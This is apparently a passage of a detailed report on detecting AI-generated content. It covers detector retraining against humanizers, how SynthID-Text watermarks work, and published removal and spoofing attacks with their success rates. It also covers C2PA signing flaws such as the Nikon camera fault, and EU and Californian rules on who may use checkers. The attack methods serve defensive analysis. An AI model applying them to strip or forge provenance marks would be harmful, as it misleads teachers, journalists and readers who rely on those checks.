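Releasing a detector of this kind would expose less than releasing a fixed one. Its results depend on the batch, so an attacker who downloads the program but lacks the operator's recent submissions cannot reproduce those results exactly. A frozen copy is much weaker, and Ren and colleagues' agent could defeat it.

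### How often to retrain

The value of retraining depends mostly on how quickly evaders adapt and how often developers retrain the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of evaders' text until they adapt and 10 per cent afterwards, and retraining every 30 days restores the rate to 90 per cent. If evaders adapt in one day, average detection is (1 × 90 + 29 × 10) / 30, or about 13 per cent. If they take 20 days, it is (20 × 90 + 10 × 10) / 30, or about 63 per cent.

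| Time evaders need to adapt | Retrained every 60 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11% | 13% | 21% |
| 5 days | 17% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 days | 37% | 63% | 90% |

In the 2020 workshops that Leibowicz and colleagues describe, one expert suggested that a day of unlimited access to a detector would be enough to build a generator that fools it. The laboratory attacks on text detectors support that estimate for a skilled team. Evaders as a group would take longer, because someone has to build the new attack into a humanizer and customers have to start using it.

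Query limits can also slow adaptation. On a web page that allows 100 checks a day, the 525 checks in Ren and colleagues' third round would take one account more than five days. With weekly retraining, lengthening evaders' adaptation time from one day to five would raise average detection from 21 to 67 per cent. With retraining every 60 days, the same delay would raise it only from 11 to 17 per cent. Limiting access therefore helps much more when the owner retrains often. An owner who has released the weights cannot slow evaders this way, and any update they also release gives evaders the new target immediately.

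These averages cover only people who adapt. With monthly retraining and one-day adaptation, a detector still catches about 75 per cent of all AI text if evaders write a fifth of it and the detector always catches 90 per cent of the rest. The calculation optimistically assumes that every update fully restores detection without adding false positives, which neither Masrour and colleagues' results nor *MASH*'s support. But evaders may need longer to adapt after each update. If their adaptation time rose in line with the number of candidates in Ren and colleagues' test, five days would become 17.5 by the third round, and average detection with monthly retraining would rise from 23 to 57 per cent.

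### Where new examples would come from

Weekly retraining requires new labelled examples every week. Developers can generate their own from new AI models. To collect humanized text, Masrour and colleagues bought basic one-month subscriptions to humanizers and used each tool up to its limit. This text made up only 0.7 per cent of their training data, so they repeated it 18 times. Developers can also collect samples from public humanizer leaderboards.

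Private evasion methods are harder to collect examples of. A developer can imitate them by attacking its own detector, as Ren and colleagues did, but real evaders may find a different weakness.

The operator of a detector on a public web page may also find training examples in what people submit. If one account submits the same essay 20 times with small changes, its owner may be trying to evade the detector, and the operator can study the version that finally passes. The operator can't see these attempts when someone runs the detector privately. Repeated submissions lack reliable labels, because honest writers also reword their own sentences to avoid a false accusation. Treating every repeated submission as AI-written would train the detector to flag those writers. Keeping the drafts would raise privacy problems too.

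Recent human writing is the hardest training material to get. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with companies in the field and found no solution except paying people to write and making sure they don't use AI. Large companies may be able to afford this, but academic groups often can't. Paid writing may also differ from what people write for themselves, so a detector trained on it could still misclassify ordinary essays.

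### Checking published work again later

An evader can test a text only against detectors that already exist. This matters less for a student's essay, which may need to pass only once, than for a journal article, which stays public for decades and which anyone can check again with a better detector. In March 2026, Pangram missed most of the GPT-5.4 abstracts in Ren and colleagues' test. A journal that had accepted such abstracts then could have caught many more by running the same files through the May update.

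Retraining on known evasions is well suited to checking archived text. *MASH* does not establish that a detector can stop an attacker who adapts again, but archived text no longer changes. Once developers have samples of a humanizer's output, they can retrain a detector on them and search for other work that passed through the same tool years earlier. To escape detection, the evader would have needed a method that stayed undetected for as long as anyone cared about the work.

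Repeated checks combine errors as an ensemble does. If each of three later detectors independently caught half of the evasive papers, together they would catch 87.5 per cent, but improved versions of one product probably miss many of the same papers. False positives also add up, so three checks that each wrongly flag a different 1 per cent of honest papers would wrongly flag 3 per cent in total. A journal can partly guard against this by running each new detector on papers it published before 2022, which AI almost certainly did not write, and discarding any detector that flags too many. But those papers are a poor test of whether a detector wrongly flags newer habits of human writing.

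Checking work later deters people only if being caught would still hurt them. A researcher can have a paper retracted and lose their reputation years afterwards, and a novelist can lose a contract. A student who has graduated may have little to fear unless the university is willing to reopen old cases. Delay also harms innocent people, because an author accused after five years may no longer have the drafts to support their account.

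A better detector next month comes too late for live fraud. If a cloned voice persuades an employee to transfer money, the payment may be gone within minutes, and a later scan of the recording can help an investigation but won't stop the transfer. A fake video released on the eve of an election can also have its effect before a better detector is available. Late detection is somewhat more useful on social media. Most people see a post soon after it appears, but a platform that later identifies a network of AI accounts can still remove them before they post again.

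## What public checking does to watermarks

Trained detectors need constant retraining because they rely on traces that AI developers and evaders keep changing. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, count this maintenance among the drawbacks of trained detectors. A watermark instead relies on a signal that the AI provider plants while generating the content. If a planted signal avoids this problem, watermarking might avoid the contest between detector and evader altogether.

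Watermarking avoids some of the problems that other detectors face. A watermark can work even if AI text looks exactly like human writing to everyone without the key, so the limit that total variation distance places on detection doesn't apply to someone who has the key. Detection stays accurate when a new model is released, as long as the provider watermarks that model's output too. The provider can also calculate the false positive rate mathematically, without collecting recent human writing. But people can still rewrite watermarked text and use a public checker to find out when the watermark is gone.

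### How SynthID-Text works

Dathathri and colleagues built SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini chatbot. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random. Often several tokens would work equally well. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". SynthID-Text changes how the model draws a token, but not the probabilities.

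First, the program combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a number called a seed. The same key and four tokens always produce the same seed, but nobody without the key can predict it. The program then uses the seed to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin for each. "Overcast" might score 1 after one sequence of four tokens and 0 after another.

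Next, the program draws two candidates using the model's usual probabilities. If only one scores 1, it becomes the next token. If their scores are equal, the program picks between them at random. The full system starts with more candidates and runs a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the seed at each position, finds the score of the token that came next, and averages the scores. About half the scores are 1 in unmarked text, and a larger share are in marked text. The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the language model.

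Readers should not notice the watermark. Across all possible seeds, each of the two candidates is equally likely to win, so every word keeps its original probability on average. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, and the share of positive ratings for marked and unmarked responses differed by 0.01 per cent.

However, the watermark works only where the model has more than one sensible way to continue. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so nothing there can carry the signal. Anthropic expects a weaker mark in code and factual passages, and perhaps no detectable mark in a person's own text that Claude has only proofread. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every word.

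### Counting matches

A single-round version shows how the evidence adds up. If the two candidates are different words, at least one scores 1 three times out of four. If they are the same word, it scores 1 half the time. If the candidates differ in 40 per cent of draws, as they would in a choice between two words with probabilities of 72 and 28 per cent, then 60 per cent of the chosen words score 1 and so match the key (0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50).

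Unmarked text matches the key about 200 times over 400 such choices, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10. Marked text matches about 240 times, four standard deviations above chance. Fewer than one unmarked text in 20,000 would match that often.

| Marked text | Choices | Matches expected by chance | Matches expected | Standard deviations above chance | Share caught at 1% false positives |
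|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 400 | 200 | 240 | 4 | About 95% |
| Half the choices rewritten | 400 | 200 | 220 | 2 | About a third |
| Unedited but short | 100 | 50 | 60 | 2 | About a third |
| Half the choices rewritten, but longer | 1,600 | 800 | 880 | 4 | About 95% |

Rewriting half the watermarked word choices weakens the evidence as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. Four times as much text would make up for this, but a teacher with one essay usually can't get more.

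Replacing one token can also spoil five matches, its own and those of the next four tokens, because each seed depends on the four preceding tokens.

### Removing, forging or avoiding the mark

A student who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as her own needs to remove its watermark. Someone else may want to add an AI system's watermark to content the system did not produce, which is called spoofing. A spoofer could blame a company for defamatory text its model did not generate, or add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of an atrocity so that people dismiss it as fake.

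The student could also use a model that adds no watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers. A public detector makes no difference to someone who uses such a model, but it can help others remove or spoof watermarks.

An attacker who knows how a watermark works can do less damage than one who has its key. SynthID-Text's method and code are public, but they don't reveal which words score 1 under Google's key. With the key, an attacker could calculate every score in private, then remove the mark with very few changes or forge it in any text. Watermarks therefore fit Kerckhoffs's principle better than trained detectors do. A provider can replace a leaked key, but it can no longer trust a match with the old one, because forgeries made after the leak would look the same as text watermarked before it.

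Publishing a watermark's algorithm helps attackers remove the watermark, even if the key stays secret. *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes an experiment in which the attackers knew the algorithm but had neither the key nor access to the provider's model. They trained small paraphrasing models against keys they had generated themselves. The rewrites evaded every watermark tested, with little loss of quality, after only a few hours of computing. The attackers did not need the real key because many different rewrites can break a watermark's pattern, whereas spoofing requires reproducing one particular pattern.

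### How well watermarks survive without a public detector

Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich measured this difference in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, using a Llama model that they had watermarked with SynthID-Text. They set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and counted only attempts that also passed a check of the text's quality or meaning.

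An existing paraphrasing program succeeded in more than 90 per cent of its attempts to remove the watermark from texts of about 1,000 tokens. Against two older watermarks, it succeeded in 2 and 26 per cent of attempts.

Spoofing was much harder. The attacker collected 30,000 responses from the watermarked model, learned which words the watermark favoured, and used this to write new texts. This succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with over 80 per cent against the older watermarks. Tripling the number of responses raised the success rate to 15 per cent. Many of the forgeries also contained statistical clues that a separate test could detect. Jovanović and colleagues had not adapted their attack to SynthID-Text, so a purpose-built one might do better.

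Both results arise partly because each seed depends on four preceding tokens. A spoofer has to learn which words score well after each of a huge number of four-token sequences, but each edit by someone removing the watermark spoils several matches. If a provider used fewer preceding tokens, removal would be harder but spoofing would be easier.

None of these attackers used the watermark detector. The spoofer only queried the watermarked model, which any chatbot user can do. The results are therefore a baseline for watermarks with secret detectors, and even then the watermark was easy to remove.

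Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without making the content much worse. This holds even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark the provider uses.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that are reasonably likely to preserve quality, and that a series of them can reach a wide range of other good answers in a reasonable time.

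Most prompts have an enormous number of good answers. Only a small fraction of them can carry the watermark, or the detector would flag too much unmarked text. Someone who keeps making small changes to a watermarked answer, rejecting any that lower its quality, will therefore probably reach a good answer that is unmarked. The new answer can differ in meaning from the original, since a student, for example, needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

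The second assumption is easier to doubt. The random search may get stuck if a task has few good answers, or if they differ too much for small changes to lead from one to another. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs many acceptable answers to choose from, so a task with a single right answer cannot carry one. Some tasks might still allow enough freedom for a watermark but too little for the search.

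Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, using a Llama model's continuations of news articles. The attack reduced the watermark signal from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above chance to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, those ratings cover only successful attacks, and small changes to a news article are a fairly easy case.

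The theorem applies only to removing watermarks and does not imply that people can forge them. A weak watermark still catches text that people copy and paste without changes, and it makes cheating less convenient. As with a trained detector, its usefulness for screening depends on how many people bother to evade it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, also thinks their main technical weakness is that they are easy to remove. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he describes recent progress on watermarking the underlying ideas instead of individual words. He hopes these watermarks will be much harder to remove, but they have no theoretical guarantee.

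### What a detector's answers add

Researchers were studying what public detectors reveal about image watermarks long before chatbots became popular. An attacker with unlimited queries can submit slightly different versions of an image and note which changes stop the detector from finding the watermark. Each answer reveals a little about the hidden signal, and with enough answers the attacker can estimate the signal and remove it with little visible damage.

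One contest gave researchers three months to remove a watermark of unknown design from three images, using a detector they could query online. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) removed the mark while keeping the highest average image quality in the first phase, as they describe in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*. Operators can defend against such attacks by limiting queries and watching for accounts that submit many items close to the detection threshold, which honest users seldom do.

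In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much a detector's answers help attackers remove or spoof text watermarks. They compared attackers who had no detector, a detector that gave only a yes-or-no verdict, and one that showed a score for every token. The removal tests used 1,000 AI answers, averaging about 360 tokens, and the spoofing tests used 1,000 human answers. The table gives attackers' success rates against Aaronson's original method with a single key, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

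| Attack | No detector | Verdict only | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of the text | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Spoofing by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Spoofing by changing up to 10% of the text | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Seeing the detector's verdict helped attackers somewhat in removing watermarks, because they could stop as soon as a version passed. Across the four watermarks in the experiment, these attackers also changed the text slightly less than attackers without a detector.

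Yes-or-no verdicts were almost no help with spoofing, because human text starts so far below the threshold that nearly every edit returns the same "no mark" answer. Scores were much more useful, since they showed the spoofer which words to change. Milis and colleagues found that a single overall probability reveals nearly as much as a score for each token, because the attacker can compare it before and after each change. A public watermark checker that displays a percentage therefore reveals far more than one that answers only yes or no.

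These experiments tested removal by fairly simple methods, and paraphrasers trained for evasion might depend even less on access to the detector. If people can already remove a watermark by rewording the text, keeping the detector secret prevents only some removals. Secrecy protects better against spoofing, but a public detector that returns only a verdict and limits queries may protect nearly as well.

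OpenAI already offers a public checker, whereas Google, according to Aaronson, has heavily restricted who can check text for its watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a tool that looks for SynthID watermarks and signed records in images, and later in audio. If the tool finds neither, it does not report that the file came from somewhere else, because people can remove both. This avoids some of the false confidence that a clean result can create.

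### Image watermarks and everyday edits

Image watermarks can look almost impossible to remove in published tests. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google DeepMind's image watermark available to partner companies. They edited 10,000 images in 30 ways, including cropping, rotating, compressing, applying colour filters and adding text. With each edit at its most severe setting, the detector caught 99.72 per cent of marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The best competing watermark reached 83.37 per cent. SynthID-Image did worst on combinations of edits, where it still caught 98.06 per cent.

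"Worst case" here means the strongest setting of an ordinary edit, such as a phone or social media app might make, and does not include adaptive attackers. The 99.72 per cent figure is good evidence that the mark survives normal sharing, but not that it survives attempts to remove it.

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks without the detector's weights impractical on a large scale. They warn that removal becomes particularly easy if the models are public, because an attacker can then calculate tiny changes that make the detector miss the watermark, as with the image detectors that Carlini and Farid attacked. Many modern image watermarks have no separate key, so publishing the detector can reveal the whole secret.

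A weakness in the marking program is also hard to repair. Google can update its detector at any time, but images already in circulation keep their old marks. Future detectors therefore have to recognise every old version of the mark, including any that attackers have learned to forge.

To counter spoofing, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider could store a compact fingerprint of each image it generates and accept a mark as genuine only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged mark would then fail the fingerprint check. However, storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

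### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for text. The provider uses two keys, choosing one at random for each token. It publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key private for a fuller check. A spoofer who uses the public detector can raise the score for the public key but learns nothing about the private key, so the two scores diverge.

In the example with 400 choices, each key would settle about 200 of them. Genuine marked text would match each key about 220 times, with 120 matches from the choices that key settled and 100 by chance from the others. If a spoofer edits a human text until it matches the public key 260 times, it will still match the private key only about 200 times. That difference of 60 is more than four times its standard deviation of about 14, so the provider can recognise the forgery.

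This weakens the public detector's evidence. A count of 220 is only two standard deviations above chance, compared with four for a single key, so the public would need four times as much text to be equally sure.

A careful spoofer can also keep the imbalance small. Milis and colleagues tested attackers who saw the public detector's scores, edited up to 20 per cent of the text and tried to stop before the imbalance became obvious. The best attack fooled the provider's full check 45 per cent of the time and the public detector 99.9 per cent. The second key therefore helps a provider defend itself against false blame, but it does not protect a reader who has only the public checker. Showing the public a verdict without a score would protect that reader better.

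The second key did little to prevent watermark removal. Plain rephrasing without using any detector still defeated the full check 81 per cent of the time. Milis and colleagues conclude that releasing half of the watermark creates a real but limited risk. Their results support this when users see only a verdict, but the risk is considerable when they see scores. They tested only their own implementations on open models, so commercial systems could give different results.

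### Watermarks designed for public checking

Digital signatures offer another way to let people check a watermark without helping them forge it. A private key creates the signature, and a matching public key can only verify it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) hide such a signature in the text. The model generates candidate passages and keeps those that encode the next part of the signature. Anyone with the public key can then extract the signature and verify it.

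This detector contains no secret, so people can run it privately as often as they like without learning how to sign a new text. SynthID-Text cannot offer this, because it uses the same key to create and check its watermark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that knowing the public key does not weaken any of the scheme's guarantees, including its resistance to edits.

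That resistance is limited, however. The scheme spreads the signature over many blocks of text, and guarantees detection only if a long enough stretch survives without any changes. For blocks of *ℓ* tokens and a signature of *s* bits, the required length is

2*ℓ*(1 + *s*) tokens.

With blocks of 10 tokens and a 256-bit signature, for example, the unbroken stretch would have to be 5,140 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words. Many student essays are shorter than that. In a longer essay, a few scattered edits could break every such stretch, whereas SynthID-Text can still combine evidence from the text between edits.

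The scheme also needs unpredictable text. The proofs assume that each block has many possible versions, so that the model can find one that encodes the right part of the signature. Formulaic letters and computer code often have too few. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction, which adds redundant information to get past short predictable passages, but it cannot increase the number of possible versions. According to Milis and colleagues, no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

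Fragility is sometimes an advantage in a watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) points out that robustness to edits can make a watermark open to attack. If a mark survives small changes, someone can insert "not" into a marked sentence and leave the company's mark on a claim that its model never made. They need neither the key nor a detector to do this. A signature that covers an unbroken passage can expose a change inside that passage, although someone could still add misleading text around it.

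Publicly verifiable watermarks therefore work better for confirming that a text came from a particular AI system than for catching people who want to hide it. Someone who receives an email from a company's AI agent could check that the agent really wrote it, and an honest sender would have no reason to remove the mark. A student who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as her own could remove the mark just by rewording the essay.

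## Signed provenance records and the rules on who may check for marks

A signature hidden in the wording of a text survives only if a long passage stays unedited. C2PA avoids this problem by storing the signature in the file's metadata. Anyone can check a C2PA record without being able to forge one, so there is little reason to restrict who can use the checker. But a record in metadata is very easy to lose, and a missing record doesn't show where a file came from.

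### How a record is signed and checked

The standard's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes how a C2PA camera signs a photo. The camera calculates a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if any of the image data changes. It lists the hash with other statements about the photo, such as details of the camera, then signs the list with a private key and embeds the signed record in the image file. An AI image generator can sign and embed a similar record, which includes a statement that AI made the image.

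A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how people can check a signature without being able to make one. Suppose the camera's maker publishes 33 and 3, and the camera keeps 7 secret. To sign a record whose own hash is 4, the camera calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the record's hash.

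If a forger changes the photo and the record, and the record's hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. The forger now needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5, and can soon find 14 by trying every possibility. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a number without the private key.

A forger could still create a new pair of keys and sign with those. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who owns the public key. C2PA (2025) uses the same kind of certificate as secure websites and publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. A checker looks for a record in the file, verifies the signature and the certificate, then recalculates the hash of the image and compares it with the one in the record.

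| What someone does to a signed file | What a working checker finds |
|---|---|
| Alters the image but keeps the record | The hash does not match |
| Alters the image and the record | The signature does not match |
| Signs the altered file with their own key | The certificate does not come from a trusted authority |
| Deletes the record | No record |
| Gets a trusted device to sign a fake | A valid record |

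### Why an open checker is safe

Someone who downloads a trained detector can calculate which changes will lower its score. A C2PA checker is much less useful to a forger. It contains only public keys, and it rejects a signature with one wrong digit just as it rejects a random number, so the forger learns nothing from failed attempts about how to get closer. The signatures therefore meet Kerckhoffs's standard of staying secure when everything except the private key is public, which trained detectors cannot meet.

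An open checker doesn't make signed records easier to remove either. A person who wants to hide that AI made an image can take a screenshot, and doesn't need a checker to know that the record is gone. Seeing a detector's verdicts does give some help to people trying to remove a text watermark.

### Records that disappear

Most provenance records disappear without anyone trying to remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that adding a record is optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that even if the record stays in the file, re-encoding changes the image data, so the record's hash no longer matches although the picture looks the same. An honest photographer's picture can therefore reach readers with an invalid record or none.

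A watermark can help recover a lost record. The company that signs an image keeps a copy of the record in a database and hides a reference number in the pixels, so a checker can look up the record later. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend this combination for AI-generated media. They also consider fingerprints, short codes that stay the same after small changes to an image. An attacker may be able to craft an image that matches another image's fingerprint or watermark and so inherits its record.

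Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of those either the file had a valid record attached or its watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. A copy that a social media site has compressed fails both tests, because compression changes the hash. The watermark could still lead to the original's record, but the checker couldn't confirm that nobody had altered the copy. A platform could avoid this by checking the record when someone uploads the file and attaching a new one after compression.

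Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in promoting the standard. Even so, its researchers expect most files to produce no result until C2PA is more common. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the origin of a file with no record as "unresolved", because the file could be AI-made or a genuine photo from an ordinary phone.

### Mistaken and compromised signers

A valid signature confirms only what the signer recorded, which can be wrong. In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack exploited a fault in a Nikon camera to make it sign an AI-generated picture. The picture then passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon paused its signing service and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates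 after major vulnerability exposed*.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that Adobe's checker still reported the picture's signature as valid months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Another checker reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation, which should have made checkers reject the picture. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional for privacy reasons, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which files someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer checkers to download a list of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids this.

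The researchers also found that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without breaking the signature. The signature can also leave parts of a file unprotected. When the researchers changed the recorded location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, a checker displayed the false location without a warning. Records can also expire, although C2PA's specification describes a signed photograph's record as valid indefinitely. An unchanged image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

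Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. The signature mathematics is sound, and the faults are in the rules for using it, so C2PA can fix them. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Public specifications and checkers let outsiders find these faults, but they also let a forger try a file on several checkers and send people to one that accepts it.

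Some attacks leave every signature valid and every statement true. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a genuine news photo. The tool correctly records that AI edited the image. If a website then displays only "AI-modified", readers may dismiss a real event as fake. Showing the original image and marking the edited area would let them judge how much the edit matters.

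### The European Code's rules on access

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help companies comply, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories commit to its mandatory measures. Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs normally need both a signed provenance record and a watermark. Plain text that people can copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt.

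Checking is generally free. The general public must be able to check any system output it may see. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its checker is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

The Code allows exceptions for two kinds of detection. The first is detecting watermarks in plain text. Companies may limit access to this to verified experts because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. The second is "forensic" detection, which looks for traces of AI without a planted mark, as a trained detector does. The drafters left this optional for companies because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Companies that do offer it may also limit it to verified experts.

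| Kind of detection | Who must have access | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Everyone who may see the content | An established open standard already exists |
| Watermarks in images, video and audio | Everyone who may see the content | Companies must protect access if open checking could weaken the mark |
| Watermarks in plain text | Verified experts, at a minimum | Lower reliability and a risk of misleading results |
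| Forensic detection, if offered | Verified experts, at a minimum | Not yet mature enough |

These exceptions are mainly meant to prevent misleading results, whereas the argument for secrecy is about what attackers can learn. The Code addresses attackers separately, by requiring good cybersecurity where uncontrolled access could compromise a mark and encouraging measures such as query limits. The restrictions on experts-only tools are temporary and should end once more reliable methods become standard.

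Unreliability is a better reason to restrict trained detectors than to restrict text watermark checkers. A provider can calculate how rarely unmarked text will match its key, so the main danger is that people will read too much into a check that finds no watermark. Clearer wording could reduce that danger. Restriction also denies would-be forgers the scores that made spoofing much easier in Milis and colleagues' tests.

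The restriction can also put an accused student at a disadvantage. Educational organisations qualify for access as experts, but students do not. A university could therefore check a student's essay for a watermark, but she could not repeat the check independently. However, the Code requires companies to provide a digitally signed copy of a result on request, and the university could share this with her. The copy identifies the text and the checker, so she could at least confirm that the university had submitted the right essay.

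Privacy rules limit some defences against evasion. A company must delete submitted content as soon as the check ends, although it may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. It can therefore notice accounts that make an unusual number of requests, but it can't keep submitted drafts to study how evaders work.

The Code covers AI providers that sign it, and doesn't stop a company such as Pangram from offering a trained detector to everyone.

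### Anthropic's and Google's checkers

Anthropic has signed the Code and follows its distinction between files and text. Anyone can use Anthropic's checker for signed files, while its text watermark detector is in private preview for the expert groups listed in the Code and some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

A positive result from either tool is limited evidence of authorship, because Claude marks any file or text it has processed, and it may only have translated a person's report or converted it to another format. A newsroom that finds the mark still has to find out what Claude did.

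Google has made a different choice for images, video and audio, where the law expects public checking and watermarks survive ordinary edits better. It launched its SynthID Detector website in 2025 for selected journalists and other professionals. On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the website was opening to the public. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's. It does not check text.

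Public access still has conditions. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which Google confirmed for *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). The website also has daily limits and bans automated bulk checking, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. If that signature also matches near-copies, it could help Google notice someone repeatedly submitting slightly altered versions of one image.

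For an image, the website reports only whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also identifies the marked segments, which helps a journalist find an AI-made insert in a real recording. An attacker can also use this information to see which parts still have a detectable watermark, though it reveals less than a numerical score would.

Google does not appear to have published the website's daily limit, but its *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a limit of about 10 image checks a day for the Gemini app. Meng and colleagues used 2,000 queries to copy a text detector. At the Gemini app's rate, an attack that needed that many queries would take 200 days with one account or two days with 100 accounts. The limits therefore work best against casual attackers, and work against organised ones only if Google can recognise linked accounts.

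Young and colleagues recommend that companies add further protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a watermark detector to the public. An attacker who learned to remove or forge one mark would then not automatically defeat the others. Google has many marked files to protect, with more than 100 billion images and videos marked by May 2026, according to figures Rijo reports.

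According to the website's help page, finding no mark does not entirely rule out AI. The file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. The newsroom with a suspicious video needs this warning, because someone planning a serious forgery can choose another generator.

### California's public detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers to offer a free public tool that detects content from their own systems. Young and colleagues give the start date as August 2026, and noted in January that the Act was still being amended. Providers must also put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content, with details such as the company's name, the system's version and the date.

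The Act therefore makes public checking part of a provider's duty, as the EU Code does for most media. It also requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues say current technology cannot achieve this. Skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden watermarks, and beginners can remove visible labels.

Later stages of the Act address the loss of records on upload. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. This could make signed records much more useful, because most people see images on platforms rather than in the original files. However, some recognised standards have no signatures, so anyone can edit the data. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will display such data beside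 signed records and that readers won't know the difference. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders for sale in California must let users add provenance data.

### What provenance can do for safety

Signed provenance records are most dependable for confirming a source. A newspaper can sign its videos, and a reader who receives a copy by email can check that nobody has altered it. An official agency can sign an emergency announcement in the same way. An impersonator may imitate the presenter's voice perfectly but cannot sign the recording with the agency's key. The reader still has to trust the agency, because a signature doesn't show that its statements are true.

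Signed records and watermarks can also help trace an incident. Suppose a fake picture of an explosion spreads online. If it carries a record with the AI system's name and the time, investigators know which company to contact, and that company may have logs that identify the account. Young and colleagues expect this to work against hobbyists and other unsophisticated offenders, but they expect attackers such as national governments to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints, even when companies use the best available versions. Weak signals can still help, since an investigator can treat a possible fingerprint match as a lead and look for other evidence.

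A third use is filtering training data. An AI developer that wants to train mainly on human-made images can discard every image with an AI mark. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made and 180 of those still have a readable mark. Discarding the 180 leaves 820 images, 120 of them AI-made, so the AI share falls from 30 to about 15 per cent. Most people who post AI images have no reason to defeat such a filter, so ordinary loss of marks matters more here than deliberate evasion.

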